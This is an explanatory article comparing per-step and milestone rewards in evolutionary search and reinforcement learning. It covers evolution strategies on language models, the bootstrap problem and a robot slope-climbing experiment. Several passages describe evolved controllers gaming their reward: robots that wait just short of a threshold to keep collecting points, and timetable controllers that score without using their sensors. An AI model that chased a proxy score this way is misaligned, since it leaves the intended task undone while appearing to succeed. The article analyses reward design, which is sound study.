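# Per-step rewards and milestone rewards in evolutionary search and reinforcement learning

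## What are per-step and milestone rewards, and how do search methods use them?

In machine learning, a reward is a number that scores behaviour. Engineers use rewards to train programs for tasks that they can judge but cannot easily write out as rules, such as walking, playing a game or solving a mathematics problem. Evolutionary search scores many versions of a program and makes altered copies of the best. Reinforcement learning usually works on one version and makes each action more or less likely according to the reward that followed it. With both methods, engineers must decide when to give rewards. They give a small per-step reward at every step of an attempt, and a milestone reward only when a particular event happens. The choice affects how quickly a search starts to make progress and which behaviour it produces.

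Suppose a wheeled robot has to reach a lamp ten metres away. Its controller, called a policy in reinforcement learning, is the program that chooses the robot's actions based on what it senses. The controller is usually a neural network, and its parameters, a long list of numbers, determine how it behaves. An episode is one trial of a controller from start to finish. In this example, an episode lasts four time steps, and the robot can move at most three metres in each. The return is the total reward the controller collects in one episode. An evolutionary search compares many controllers, called candidates, and ranks each by a single number, its fitness. Fitness is often just the return, or the average return over several episodes when chance affects the result.

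A per-step reward for this robot might give one point for every metre it moves closer to the lamp during a time step. Researchers also call this a dense reward, or a cumulative reward when they sum it over the steps. A milestone reward, or sparse reward, might give ten points when the robot touches the lamp and nothing before that. A robot that moves nine metres closer but stops one metre short earns nine points from the per-step reward and none from the milestone reward.

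Per-step rewards are often shaping rewards, which reward behavior that helps achieve the goal but is not the goal itself. Milano and Nolfi (2022), in *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods*, give the example of a walking robot that earns points for staying upright as well as for its speed towards the destination.

### Three ways to turn reward into a better controller

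A genetic algorithm begins with a population of random controllers. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan et al., 2017) applied a simple version to Atari video games, with 1,000 candidate controllers, each a neural network with more than four million parameters. In every generation, each candidate plays an episode, and its fitness is the sum of its rewards, which here is the final game score. The algorithm keeps only the top few candidates as parents. It then repeatedly copies a randomly chosen parent and adds a small random number to every parameter of the copy, until one place is left in the new population. That place goes to an unaltered copy of the best candidate. Because a weaker candidate could get the top score in one lucky episode, the algorithm tests the top ten on 30 more episodes each and chooses the one with the highest average.

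Only the order of the scores matters in this kind of selection. If three robots score 4, 6 and 9 and the algorithm keeps one as a parent, it would keep the same robot if the scores were 4, 6 and 900.

An evolution strategy, in its basic form, uses the size of the scores too. In the version that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, made popular, the search holds one central set of parameters, θ, and surrounds it with n noisy copies. Copy number i has the parameters θ + σεᵢ, where εᵢ is random noise and σ sets how far the copies spread. Each copy runs an episode and reports its return, Fᵢ. The update is then

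new θ = θ + α × (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + Fₙεₙ) / (nσ)

where α is the step size. In words, θ moves towards the copies that scored well and away from those that scored badly. Suppose the robot's controller has a single parameter, a steering strength of 0.50, and the search tries two copies with σ = 0.1 and noise of +1 and −1. The copy at 0.60 returns 9 points and the copy at 0.40 returns 5. The sum is 9 − 5 = 4, and dividing by nσ = 0.2 gives 20. With α = 0.001 the steering strength rises to 0.52. Had both copies returned 7 points, it would have stayed where it was. In their own runs Salimans and colleagues replaced the returns with their ranks before each update, to remove the influence of freak scores, so there too only the order counted.

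A policy-gradient reinforcement learner puts its randomness in the actions instead. The controller outputs probabilities, and the robot draws an action from them at every time step. REINFORCE, the oldest method of this type, waits for the episode to end and then goes back over it. For each step t it adds up the reward that arrived from that step onwards, Gₜ, and changes the parameters by

change in θ = α × Gₜ × ∇ ln π(aₜ | sₜ)

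The last term is the direction to move the parameters to make action aₜ more probable in situation sₜ. A larger Gₜ moves them further in that direction.

Suppose the robot drives forward with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and otherwise turns on the spot. The parameter θ starts at 0, so p starts at 50%, and the gradient term is +0.5 for every forward move and −0.5 for every turn. In one episode the robot turns, drives forward twice, and turns again, gaining 0, 2, 2 and 0 metres. The total reward from each step onwards is therefore 4, 4, 2 and 0. Multiplying each total by that step's gradient term gives pushes of −2, +2, +1 and 0, which sum to +1. With a learning rate of α = 0.1, θ rises to 0.1 and the probability of driving forward rises to about 52.5%.

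The robot's opening turn received credit for four points only because they came after it. The turn may have helped earn them by pointing the robot at the lamp, but one episode isn't enough to tell. Working out which actions were responsible for a reward is called the credit-assignment problem. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) illustrates it with chess, where the only reward is +1, −1 or 0 at the end of the game, and a win can hardly be due to the final move alone.

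Many reinforcement learners learn a value function, an estimate of the expected return from each situation, and credit an action only with the return beyond that estimate. Temporal-difference methods update the estimate after a single step, using the reward just received and the estimated value of the next situation. Many learners also discount rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ, slightly below one, for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value. As *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) points out, discounting gives actions close to a reward a stronger signal whether or not they contributed to it.

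### What evolution leaves out

If the same robot makes the same four moves but receives all four points at the end of the episode, the reward from each step onwards becomes 4, 4, 4 and 4. The pushes become −2, +2, +2 and −2, and the update is zero. Over many episodes, the average update would be the same as when each reward arrives immediately, but a single episode now gives less information about which moves were good. The change would not affect a genetic algorithm or an evolution strategy, because the total is still 4.

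Evolution uses an episode's total reward and ignores when the points arrived, whereas most reinforcement learning tries to credit individual actions. Salimans and colleagues showed analytically that the variance of a simple policy-gradient update grows almost in proportion to the number of time steps, while the variance of an evolution strategy's update does not depend on episode length. They concluded that evolution strategies are attractive when episodes are long, actions have lasting effects and no good value estimates are available. However, evolution discards information, so a winning candidate gets credit for everything it did, including its mistakes.

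The most common reinforcement learning methods for language models do not reward each action separately. An action is one token, which is a word or piece of a word, and the reward often comes from a check on the finished answer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that REINFORCE and GRPO give every token in an answer the same signal. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) scores an answer by comparing it with other answers to the same prompt. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this approach as simple and scalable but notes that it remains hard to know which tokens caused a success or failure.

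Evolution may lose little by ignoring individual tokens if the reinforcement learner doesn't separate good tokens from bad either. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tested evolution on language models with billions of parameters, using only 30 noisy copies of the model per update and one reward per answer. The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target number. A Qwen model with three billion parameters improved from 10.0% correct to 60.5%, while the best reinforcement-learning run reached 32.5%. The evolution strategy scored higher on all seven models, though its lead on the smallest Llama model was small (16.8% to 14.5%). These results cover only one type of puzzle, but they show that evolution can work on models this large with a single reward at the end of each attempt.

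### Dense in time, or graded across candidates

Sparse reward can be a problem for evolution as well as for reinforcement learning. A reward can be called sparse because it lacks either of two properties. It is dense in time if it is given at many steps within an episode, and it is graded across candidates if better candidates collect higher totals, even when all of them are still far from success. Milano and Nolfi write that evolutionary algorithms do not suffer from sparsity, because fitness sums the rewards of the whole episode. They are right about timing, but summing cannot ensure the condition that Salimans and colleagues state, which is that some members of the population must achieve a better return than others.

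Let three controllers, A, B and C, bring the robot 4, 6 and 9 metres closer to the lamp. None of them touches it. One point per metre gained, paid at once, is both dense and graded:

| Controller | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 9 |

The same points, paid when the episode ends, are graded but not dense:

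| Controller | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

One point for every step in which the motor is running is dense but not graded:

| Controller | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

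An evolutionary search picks C under either per-metre reward. It has no basis for choosing under the motor reward, however often that reward is given. The ten-point milestone is neither dense nor graded among these three candidates, because each scores zero.

A reinforcement learner can sometimes learn even when totals are tied. If A, B and C had each collected four points at different moments, a policy-gradient method could still have reinforced the moves that came just before the points. It cannot do this with the motor reward, because every move is followed by the same reward.

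Moving reward around within an episode also doesn't change which controllers are best. *RUDDER* (2018) proves that two versions of a task have the same best controllers if they give every controller the same expected return. Moving reward can still change how hard those controllers are to find.

The added difficulty of a late reward varies. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) compared early and late rewards using PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the controller. The controller had to repeat ten symbols in reverse order. One version of the task gave a tenth of a point for each correct symbol, and the other gave the same total at the end. Across six network designs, the success rates of the two versions never differed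 by more than two percentage points. Three of the designs failed almost completely on both versions, so they offer little evidence about reward timing. The late reward did no visible harm to the designs that could do the task, although ten symbols is a short delay.

Which behaviour was rewarded mattered much more. In another of their tasks, the controller had to find an invisible path and remember it. With a reward only for success, the five designs with a memory succeeded in 14 to 20% of test episodes. Adding a reward for each bit of forward progress raised this to between 26 and 75%. An equally frequent but tiny reward for stepping back onto familiar tiles lowered it to between 2 and 7%, although following the path was still the best possible behaviour. Frequent rewards therefore don't always help, even when a method is designed to exploit their timing.

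### Plateaus and peaks

Researchers describe these situations as fitness landscapes, an idea that the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. Every possible controller has a place on a map, similar controllers lie close together, and the height of the ground is the fitness. Search methods look for higher ground, where the controllers have higher fitness.

A plateau is a group of neighbouring controllers that all score the same, so small changes to a controller don't improve its score. The motor reward creates a plateau because any robot that keeps its motor on gets the same score wherever it goes on the map.

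A local optimum is a candidate solution that no small change improves, although better candidates exist elsewhere. If a robot is rewarded for each metre it gets closer to a lamp, and a wall blocks the direct path, the robot can get stuck at a local optimum against the wall, because any detour first loses reward. Such and colleagues note that local optima are often not much of a problem when deep networks learn from labelled examples, but remain one in reinforcement learning, where the reward can lead a controller away from the best behaviour.

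A wrong optimum occurs when the behaviour with the highest possible reward is not the intended one. If the lamp robot earns a point for each metre driven in any direction, driving straight to the lamp and stopping earns 10 points, while circling at full speed earns 12. A more thorough search may escape a local optimum, but it will only find a wrong optimum sooner.

The designer therefore faces a trade-off. A milestone reward can be given for the intended event itself, which makes it less likely that the wrong behaviour will score highest, but early candidates may all score zero, leaving the search no basis for choosing between them. A per-step reward can separate candidates from the first generation onwards, but it often measures a proxy for the task, and the search may then settle on a behaviour that scores well on the proxy without doing the task. In the small evolutionary experiment in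 *Sooner than Expected* (2016), evolution found a "cheap trick" for raising the summed per-step reward, and the intended behaviour did not evolve.

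## Why can a milestone-only reward fail to start a search?

When no controller in the first generation reaches the milestone, a milestone-only reward gives them all the same score, so selection has no basis for favoring any of them. Researchers call this the bootstrap problem, which arises when a task is so demanding that all early candidates do equally badly and there is almost no selective pressure on them. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (Gomes, Urbano and Christensen, 2013) credits the idea to a 1997 paper by Gomez and Miikkulainen and a 2009 paper by Mouret and Doncieux.

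Gomes and colleagues distinguish the bootstrap problem, as when every robot in a population scores zero, from deception, where fitness varies but selecting for higher fitness leads away from the goal. The robot stuck against a wall on its way to the lamp is a case of deception.

### The odds that every candidate fails

Let p be the probability that a random controller reaches the milestone in its episode. It fails with probability 1 − p. For N independent random controllers, the probability that all of them fail is

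P(every candidate scores zero) = (1 − p)^N

With a population of 150 and p = 0.01, this is 0.99^150, or about 22%. The table also gives the result for 300 generations of blind sampling, in which the search draws 150 new random controllers each generation (45,000 in all) and learns nothing from earlier ones.

| p | All 150 fail in one generation | All 45,000 fail in 300 generations |
|---|---|---|
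| 0.01 | 22.1% | practically 0% |
| 0.001 | 86.1% | practically 0% |
| 0.0001 | 98.5% | 1.1% |
| 0.000001 | 99.985% | 95.6% |

At p = 0.0001, every candidate in the first generation will almost certainly score zero, but blind sampling would still find a success in about 99% of runs, after 67 generations on average. A milestone reward therefore delays the search at this difficulty but rarely prevents it from starting. When p is about 1 in 65,000, a run has a 50% chance of never finding a success.

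Probabilities that low are easy to reach. Suppose the lamp robot has to make several correct turns in a row, and a random controller has a one-in-ten chance of getting each turn right. Then p, the chance of getting them all right, is 0.01 for two turns, 0.0001 for four and 0.000001 for six. The search needs roughly 3/p candidates for a 95% chance of at least one success, so each extra turn multiplies that number by ten.

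Engineers can respond by testing more candidates. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduces EGGROLL, which adds a compressed form of random noise to a network's parameters. This saves computation and memory and greatly speeds up evolution strategies, including for controllers that start from scratch. But even a hundredfold increase in candidates would make up for only two of the robot's turns.

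The formula also assumes that every candidate has the same p. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) proved in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* that, for a given average p, a population whose candidates differ in p is more likely to include a success than a uniform one. If two candidates each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19%. It rises to 20% if one has a 20% chance and the other has none.

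### What selection does with a tie

A genetic algorithm has to choose parents even when every candidate scores zero. Its tie-breaking rule picks them, in effect at random, and the algorithm makes altered copies of them. Gomes and colleagues describe the population as starting to drift in an uninteresting region. Drift may do worse than random sampling because children resemble their parents. If the parents are far from success, most of their children will be too, and 45,000 descendants can explore less of the search space than 45,000 new random controllers. Some methods keep such a population exploring by rewarding behaviour that differs from earlier behaviour.

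When all returns are zero, an evolution strategy's update is also zero, so the next generation is another random sample from the same neighbourhood. If the program converts returns to ranks and breaks ties by position in the list, the update instead moves the search in a random direction.

However, an evolution strategy can make progress even when no copy beats the central controller. Suppose the robot's central controller has a steering strength of 0.50 and scores 9 points, while the copy at 0.60 scores 7 and the copy at 0.40 scores 3. With the same noise and step size as before, the update is 0.001 × (7 − 3) / 0.2 = 0.02, which moves the steering strength to 0.52. If scores follow a parabola through these three results, the new controller scores 9.24.

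In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in language models. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Each update used 30 noisy copies of the model, each scored on 800 problems. Partway through training, the share of copies that beat the central model fell to about zero, but the central model kept improving. With less noise, more copies beat the central model, but it improved more slowly. Moving it towards only the best of the 30 copies also improved it, but less than combining all 30.

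An evolution strategy needs its candidates' scores to differ, but it can use those differences even when every candidate is worse than the current one. If the only reward is for reaching a milestone and no candidate reaches it, all candidates get the same score.

### Late rewards and unearned rewards

Milano and Nolfi's claim that evolutionary algorithms do not suffer from sparse rewards is compatible with the bootstrap problem. They use "sparse rewards" to mean "rewards obtained after a sequence of actions", whereas in the bootstrap problem no candidate earns the reward at all.

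Lichodzijewski and Heywood (2010), in *Binary versus Real-valued Reward Functions under Coevolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, ran an experiment that separates the two conditions. They evolved teams of small programs to reverse a truck and trailer around a wall to a target point. An episode lasted up to 600 time steps, and both of the rewards that they compared came only at the end. The binary reward was one point if the back of the trailer finished within a metre of the target along both axes and less than 45° out of line, and zero otherwise. The real-valued reward was

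1 / (x² + y² + Θ² + 1)

where x and y give the trailer's final position relative to the target and Θ is its angle. A trailer that stops in line with the target but 3 metres off along one axis and 4 along the other earns 1/26, or about 0.038. At 6 and 8 metres off it earns 1/101, or about 0.010. Both trailers earn zero under the binary reward. A jackknifed truck earned zero under either one.

Each run had 128 teams and 64 starting positions, and lasted 1,000 generations. Lichodzijewski and Heywood either drew the starting positions at random or evolved them alongside the teams, favouring positions from which some teams did better than others. In a third version, they also protected distinct groups of evolving positions so that they didn't all become alike. With two rewards, this made six set-ups of 30 runs each. The final test used 1,000 new positions and the binary standard of success, whichever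 reward the teams had trained on.

When starting positions were random, the search with the binary reward effectively failed to find positions from which any team scored, while the search with the real-valued reward performed more dependably than either method that evolved the positions. Timing cannot explain the difference, because both rewards came at the same moment, but only the real-valued reward could distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt.

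The binary reward worked to some extent when the starting positions also evolved, and it worked best with protected groups. A position near the target and facing it is easy enough that some teams succeed from it while others fail, and because of these mixed results the position is kept for the next generation. Nine in ten new positions were altered copies of existing ones, so training could spread outwards from the easy cases. In effect, the method raised p by changing the starting positions without changing the reward.

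Grading the reward did not guarantee good results. Under the real-valued reward, the best run with protected groups solved 853 of the 1,000 test cases, but the best run that evolved positions without protecting groups solved only 271 because its starting positions had become too similar. Lichodzijewski and Heywood also warned that a real-valued reward can register many meaningless differences between teams. Their results come from one task and one unusual algorithm, but few experiments vary the grading of a reward while keeping its timing fixed.

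### Why a pretrained language model can start from a reward for the answer

A randomly initialised language model would have almost no chance of earning a reward for correct answers. If it chose each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, the probability of producing one particular ten-token answer would be 1 in 10^50. No population is large enough to make success likely at those odds. Pretraining on text greatly raises the chance of a reward, because the model starts the search able to write readable sentences and plausible equations.

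The smallest model that Qiu and colleagues tested, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, solved 0.1% of Countdown puzzles before training. The evolution strategy raised this to 14.4%, while the best reinforcement-learning run reached 0.5%. They suggest that the model was too weak for reinforcement learning to find better answers to learn from, whereas adding noise to the parameters can create a better model directly.

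A success rate of 0.1% can be enough to start a search because each copy answers many questions. If 30 copies answered one question each, there would be a 97% chance that all 30 answers were wrong. If each copy answers 200 questions, the number Qiu and colleagues used for training, there are 6,000 answers, and the chance that all of them are wrong is 0.999^6000, or about 0.25%, assuming the answers are independent. Averaging over many questions also turns a right-or-wrong reward into a graded score, since a copy with three correct answers scores higher than a copy with two.

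This result doesn't cleanly test a reward for correct answers alone, because the reward also included a score for format. In an example in the paper's appendix, a correct answer earns a total reward of 1.1. A wrong answer in the right format therefore seems to have earned about 0.1, so the copies could have received different rewards before any of them solved a puzzle.

Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, measured how often ties occur. In their version of the method, copies come in pairs with opposite noise, and the update depends on the difference between the two scores. If a pair ties with probability q, all N pairs tie with probability q^N, which has the same form as (1 − p)^N. They estimate q for a right-or-wrong reward as

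q ≈ 1 / √(4πB × p₀(1 − p₀)(1 − ρ))

Here B is the number of questions in a batch, p₀ is the model's initial accuracy, and ρ measures how much the two copies tend to get the same questions right. Ties become rarer as the batch grows, and more common as accuracy approaches 0% or 100% or as the copies become more alike.

Cho and Han checked the formula on three Qwen models that already solved between 31% and 64% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With four questions per batch, 35 to 50% of pairs tied, compared with 12.5 to 14% with 32 questions. Five pairs were always enough for a 95% chance that the two scores differed in at least one pair. But if a model started at 0.1%, with 16 questions per batch, both copies in a pair would score zero about 97% of the time. With 30 pairs, every copy would score zero in about 38% of updates.

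Progress requires differences between scores, but Cho and Han's training runs show that these differences are not enough. With two pairs per update, all three models collapsed towards zero accuracy when the program rescaled the score differences to a standard size, as Qiu and colleagues do. Rescaling two numbers gives the same result whether they differ by one correct answer or by ten, so the model takes a full-sized step on what may be noise. Without rescaling, the 1.5-billion-parameter model rose to about 55% on GSM8K. The half-billion-parameter model avoided collapse but did not improve, even though most of its pairs had different scores.

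Cho and Han also tested a continuous reward, the log-probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Even a tiny parameter change alters this probability slightly, so ties almost never occur and a single pair per update can be enough. But this reward requires a known correct answer and access to the model's probabilities, while a right-or-wrong check requires only the output.

Pretraining also makes it more likely that a random change to the parameters will help. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports tests of 1,000 random changes to each of several Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Changes that improved performance on a task were common close to the pretrained parameters, and more common in the larger models. They were common enough for random guessing to work as a training method, although a change that helped with one task often made others worse. Ba and colleagues likewise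 found that larger models need smaller populations. This may explain why 30 copies were enough for Qiu and colleagues. According to *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), their result contradicted a long-held assumption that evolution strategies need thousands of copies.

Training can also affect the chance of a rare success. Ba and colleagues trained three models on GSM8K with evolution and with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that compares answers to the same prompt. GRPO raised single-attempt accuracy more on average, but in 15 of 18 comparisons it left the model less likely than the original to find a correct answer in 16 or 32 attempts. Evolution raised the average success rate on one attempt and on many. However, evolution's scores still tie at zero when no copy of the model can solve any question in a batch, and GRPO has the same difficulty with all-fail groups, where every attempt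 at a task fails.

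## What happened when both rewards were tried on one small task?

*Sooner than Expected* compared a milestone reward, a per-step reward and two combinations of rewards on the same task. Thomas Schmickl, Payam Zahadat and Heiko Hamann wanted to find the simplest task that ordinary evolution cannot solve when it starts from random networks. They took two tasks that evolution solves easily, climbing a slope and descending it, and required one robot to do both in turn. They called the task Wankelmut, German for fickleness, because the robot abandons each goal as soon as it reaches it. None of the rewards produced the intended behaviour, but the controllers failed in different ways.

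*Wankelmut* (Schmickl, Zahadat and Hamann, 2021) republished the experiment as a journal article. One of the journal's three reviewers said the results were identical to those from 2016, and another asked why the paper presented nothing new after four years. The two versions therefore count as one piece of evidence.

### A slope, two sensors and a goal that flips

The simulated robot moves along a row of N cells. It can move by at most one cell per time step and cannot leave the row. Each cell has a quality, which could stand for height, light or temperature. The quality of cell i is

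quality(i) = erf(4(i − N/2) / N)

where erf, the Gauss error function, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1. Schmickl and colleagues do not state N. In a row of 20 cells, numbered 0 to 19, the formula gives these values:

| Cell | 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 17 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | −0.995 | −0.952 | −0.843 | 0 | 0.843 | 0.952 | 0.989 |

The robot's two sensors report the quality of the cells to its left and right. At a wall, the sensor on that side reports the quality of the robot's own cell. The slope is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends, so the two readings differ by about 0.45 at cell 10 but by only 0.04 at cell 18. The robot therefore has the least information about direction at the ends, where it needs to turn round.

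The robot's goal is to go uphill at first. It switches to downhill when the robot reaches a cell whose quality is at or above an upper threshold, and back to uphill when the robot reaches a cell at or below a lower threshold. The paper does not give the two thresholds either, but +0.95 and −0.95 are a reasonable guess, because the hand-written solution uses them. With those values, a robot that starts at cell 10 has to go right to cell 17, left to cell 3, right to cell 17 again, and so on until the episode ends.

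The simulation tracks the current goal to score the robot, but the robot cannot sense that goal. At cell 10, the sensors read −0.22 and +0.22 whether the robot is going up or down, yet the correct moves are opposite. A controller that responds only to its current readings must make the same move in both cases, so it cannot solve the task. The robot needs at least one bit of memory to record which way it is going.

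The hand-written program is only a few lines long. It stores the goal as +1 for uphill or −1 for downhill. At each time step, it compares the two readings and moves towards the higher one if the goal is uphill, or the lower one if downhill. It then averages the readings and reverses the goal if the average has passed 0.95 on the way up or −0.95 on the way down. This works on a slope of any length or steepness, as long as quality rises all the way from one threshold to the other.

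The printed program has an error. It multiplies by the stored goal both when it compares the readings and when it sets the motor, so the two minus signs cancel on the way down. A robot that ran the program exactly as printed would climb in both phases and stay at the top. The version used for the results presumably worked, since Schmickl and colleagues treated its score as the highest a correct controller could reach. In a 20-cell row, a corrected program that starts in the middle makes 14 switches in 250 steps. That fits the paper's charts for the switch reward, whose scale ends at 16.

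### Which solutions count

Schmickl and colleagues wanted a reactive controller that decides where to go from its sensor readings and uses memory only where the readings are not enough, as the hand-written program does. They also describe a controller that reads its sensors once to choose a direction, drives on without comparing them, and turns when a reading becomes extreme. Like the hand-written program, it needs one bit of memory.

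A third kind of controller could get full marks from the milestone reward for switches without being what Schmickl and colleagues wanted. Because the row never changes length, a controller could use its first readings to work out which end is high, then follow a memorised timetable with a fixed number of steps right and left. They rule this out as a solution because it would fail on a longer or shorter slope. The milestone reward did not penalise timetables, so they had to look for them afterwards by testing the controllers in worlds that evolution had not used.

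### The networks and the genetic algorithm

Schmickl and colleagues evolved two types of neural network, each with 11 neurons. The first, which they call simply an artificial neural network (ANN), passes signals through layers of 2, 3, 3, 2 and 1 neurons, from the two sensors to the motor. Each neuron in the middle layer also receives its own previous output and those of its neighbours, and these loops can serve as memory. A neuron with total input x outputs

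1 / (1 + e^(−20x)) − 0.5

which is steep enough that an input of 0.1 already produces 0.38, out of a maximum of 0.5. Two networks that Schmickl and colleagues built by hand solved the task, and they chose the layout so that it could contain one of them. The layout therefore did not make a solution impossible.

The second type was a continuous-time recurrent neural network (CTRNN), in which any neuron can connect to any other and each has an internal value that changes gradually. The value yᵢ of neuron i follows

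τᵢ × dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(gⱼ(yⱼ + bⱼ)) + Iᵢ

The first term on the right makes the value decay towards zero. The sum takes each neuron's signal, applies a bias b, a gain g and the S-shaped function σ, multiplies the result by a connection weight w, and adds up the results for all the neurons. The last term, I, is outside input, here from the sensors. The time constant τ sets how slowly the neuron responds. The values in such a network can rise and fall repeatedly even when its input is constant, which makes it well suited to timetables.

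A simple genetic algorithm searched for the ANN's 41 connection weights and the CTRNN's 121 weights, 11 biases and 11 time constants. Each run had a population of 150 and lasted 300 generations. Schmickl and colleagues did 30 runs for each combination of network and reward, and an episode lasted 250 time steps unless they shortened it. The best candidate of each generation survived unchanged, and the algorithm picked the other parents with a probability proportional to their fitness. It copied the parents without mixing them, and changed each ANN weight with a probability of 30% by a random amount of up to 0.4 in either direction. For the CTRNN, that probability was 10%, and one bias and one time constant also changed each time.

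The paper gives inconsistent ranges for the CTRNN's random starting weights, −15 to 15 in the text and −0.5 to 0.5 in the table of parameters. The difference affects how much of the search space evolution could explore. Without selection, a weight that changes in one generation out of ten, by up to 0.4, would typically drift by about 1.3 over 300 generations. That is more than the width of the narrow range but less than a twentieth of the width of the wide one. If the text is right, each run was largely limited to weights close to those it started with.

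### The rewards

Schmickl and colleagues defined three rewards. The switch reward is the milestone reward. It gives one point for each correct switch, so a controller that makes n of them in an episode earns

R_switch = n

The cumulative reward is the per-step reward. With the goal written as +1 for uphill and −1 for downhill, it adds up

R_cum = Σ quality(position at step t) × goal at step t

over all the steps of the episode. A robot on cell 15 of the 20-cell row earns 0.84 points per step while its goal is uphill and loses 0.84 per step while its goal is downhill.

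The final-position reward applies the same formula to the last step only:

R_final = quality(last position) × goal at the last step

Of two candidates that have never switched, the one that ends further up the slope earns a larger reward, though this reward is not given at every step.

Fitness was a weighted sum of the three, and the experiment used four sets of weights:

| Reward scheme | Switch | Cumulative | Final position |
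|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cumulative | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Final position + switch | 100 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Cumulative + switch | 100 | 0.01 | 0 |

The algorithm chose parents with probability proportional to their fitness. The cumulative and final-position rewards can both be negative, which could produce negative probabilities, and the paper does not explain how the algorithm handled this.

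### Switch reward alone

The first runs used the switch reward and a single world, with the high end always on the same side. Fitness rose quickly to a very high level with both types of network. The bootstrap problem did not stop these runs, because a random controller that always drives the robot towards the high end will cross the upper threshold once and earn its first point.

To find out what had evolved, Schmickl and colleagues put the best controllers into a mirrored world, with the high end on the other side. Both types failed. They set off in the wrong direction, and after a while they stopped going back and forth. Their paths did differ somewhat from those in the original world, so the sensors had some effect, but the controllers were mostly following a timetable that suited one world. (The paper's discussion later cites the ANN's path from these same runs as evidence that evolution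 easily finds reactive climbing. The failure in the mirrored world is hard to square with that.)

From then on, every candidate ran one episode in each world. Schmickl and colleagues first used the average of the two scores as the candidate's fitness, and then the lower of the two. The lower score was the stricter test, because a candidate could no longer make up for failing in one world by doing well in the other. Scores were harder to earn, but neither version produced a reactive controller. They still used the lower score in all later comparisons, because it put the most pressure on controllers to use their sensors.

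A calculation for the 20-cell row suggests why the mirrored world did not help more. It counts a switch whenever the goal flips, and all three controllers start at cell 10:

| Controller | First world | Mirrored world | Average | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives right and stays at the wall | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sweeps from wall to wall, ignoring its sensors | 13 | 12 | 12.5 | 12 |
| Hand-written program, corrected | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

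Taking the lower score eliminates the controller that only drives right. It hardly affects the one that sweeps blindly. That controller starts in the wrong direction in one of the worlds and loses a switch or two, but then scores about as often as a correct controller. Since the algorithm picked parents in proportion to fitness, a reactive controller with 14 points would have been only 17% more likely to be picked than a blind one with 12.

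Using the lower score also makes the first point harder to get. A candidate now has to switch in both worlds, so it must either respond to its sensors or turn round at least once. This could have brought back the bootstrap problem, but the paper does not report how many early candidates scored zero, so we can't tell how serious the problem was.

### Cumulative reward alone

Schmickl and colleagues next dropped the switch reward and used only the cumulative one. They expected this to reduce the bootstrap problem, because every step in the right direction would be rewarded, even an early correct turn by a controller that never reached a threshold.

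The cumulative reward did give the search a signal, and both types of network scored higher than the hand-written program. The robots' paths showed that they went to the edge of the threshold zone, stopped just before the point where the goal would flip, and stayed there for the rest of the episode. Waiting there gave a higher score because crossing the threshold would have turned a high reward per step into an equally large penalty. The ANNs used this strategy more effectively than the CTRNNs. Schmickl and colleagues called the idea of a cumulative reward "exceptionally bad".

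The waiting robots seem to have earned less than they could have. The paper describes them as collecting the maximum reward, but the charts of these runs end at 150 points, or 0.6 per step. A robot that climbed straight to a cell of quality 0.9 and waited there would collect more than 200. The thresholds in the simulation may have been lower than 0.95, or the robots may have arrived slowly or hovered over several cells. Fitness was also the lower of two scores, so a lower score in one world would hide a good result in the other. A controller could still wait imperfectly and outscore one that did the task.

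One reviewer of the 2021 version objected to calling this behaviour a "cheap trick", arguing that if the behaviour is wrong, something is missing from the design of the experiment. Schmickl and colleagues had made a similar point in 2016, writing that researchers usually blame such results on a badly designed fitness function. The objection is sound for the cumulative reward, because waiting at the threshold was a wrong optimum.

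### Final position plus switch

The first combination gave 100 points for each correct switch and at most 0.01 points for the final position. Schmickl and colleagues meant the small reward to help the search start, since a robot that moved in the right direction would score slightly more than one that did not, even if it never reached a threshold. The small reward counted only once, so a robot gained nothing by waiting in a good place for the whole episode.

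The waiting disappeared, but the intended behaviour still did not evolve. The highest-scoring CTRNNs zigzagged quickly across the row without reacting to what was there. In one of the two worlds they set off in the wrong direction, as the blind sweeper in the calculation does.

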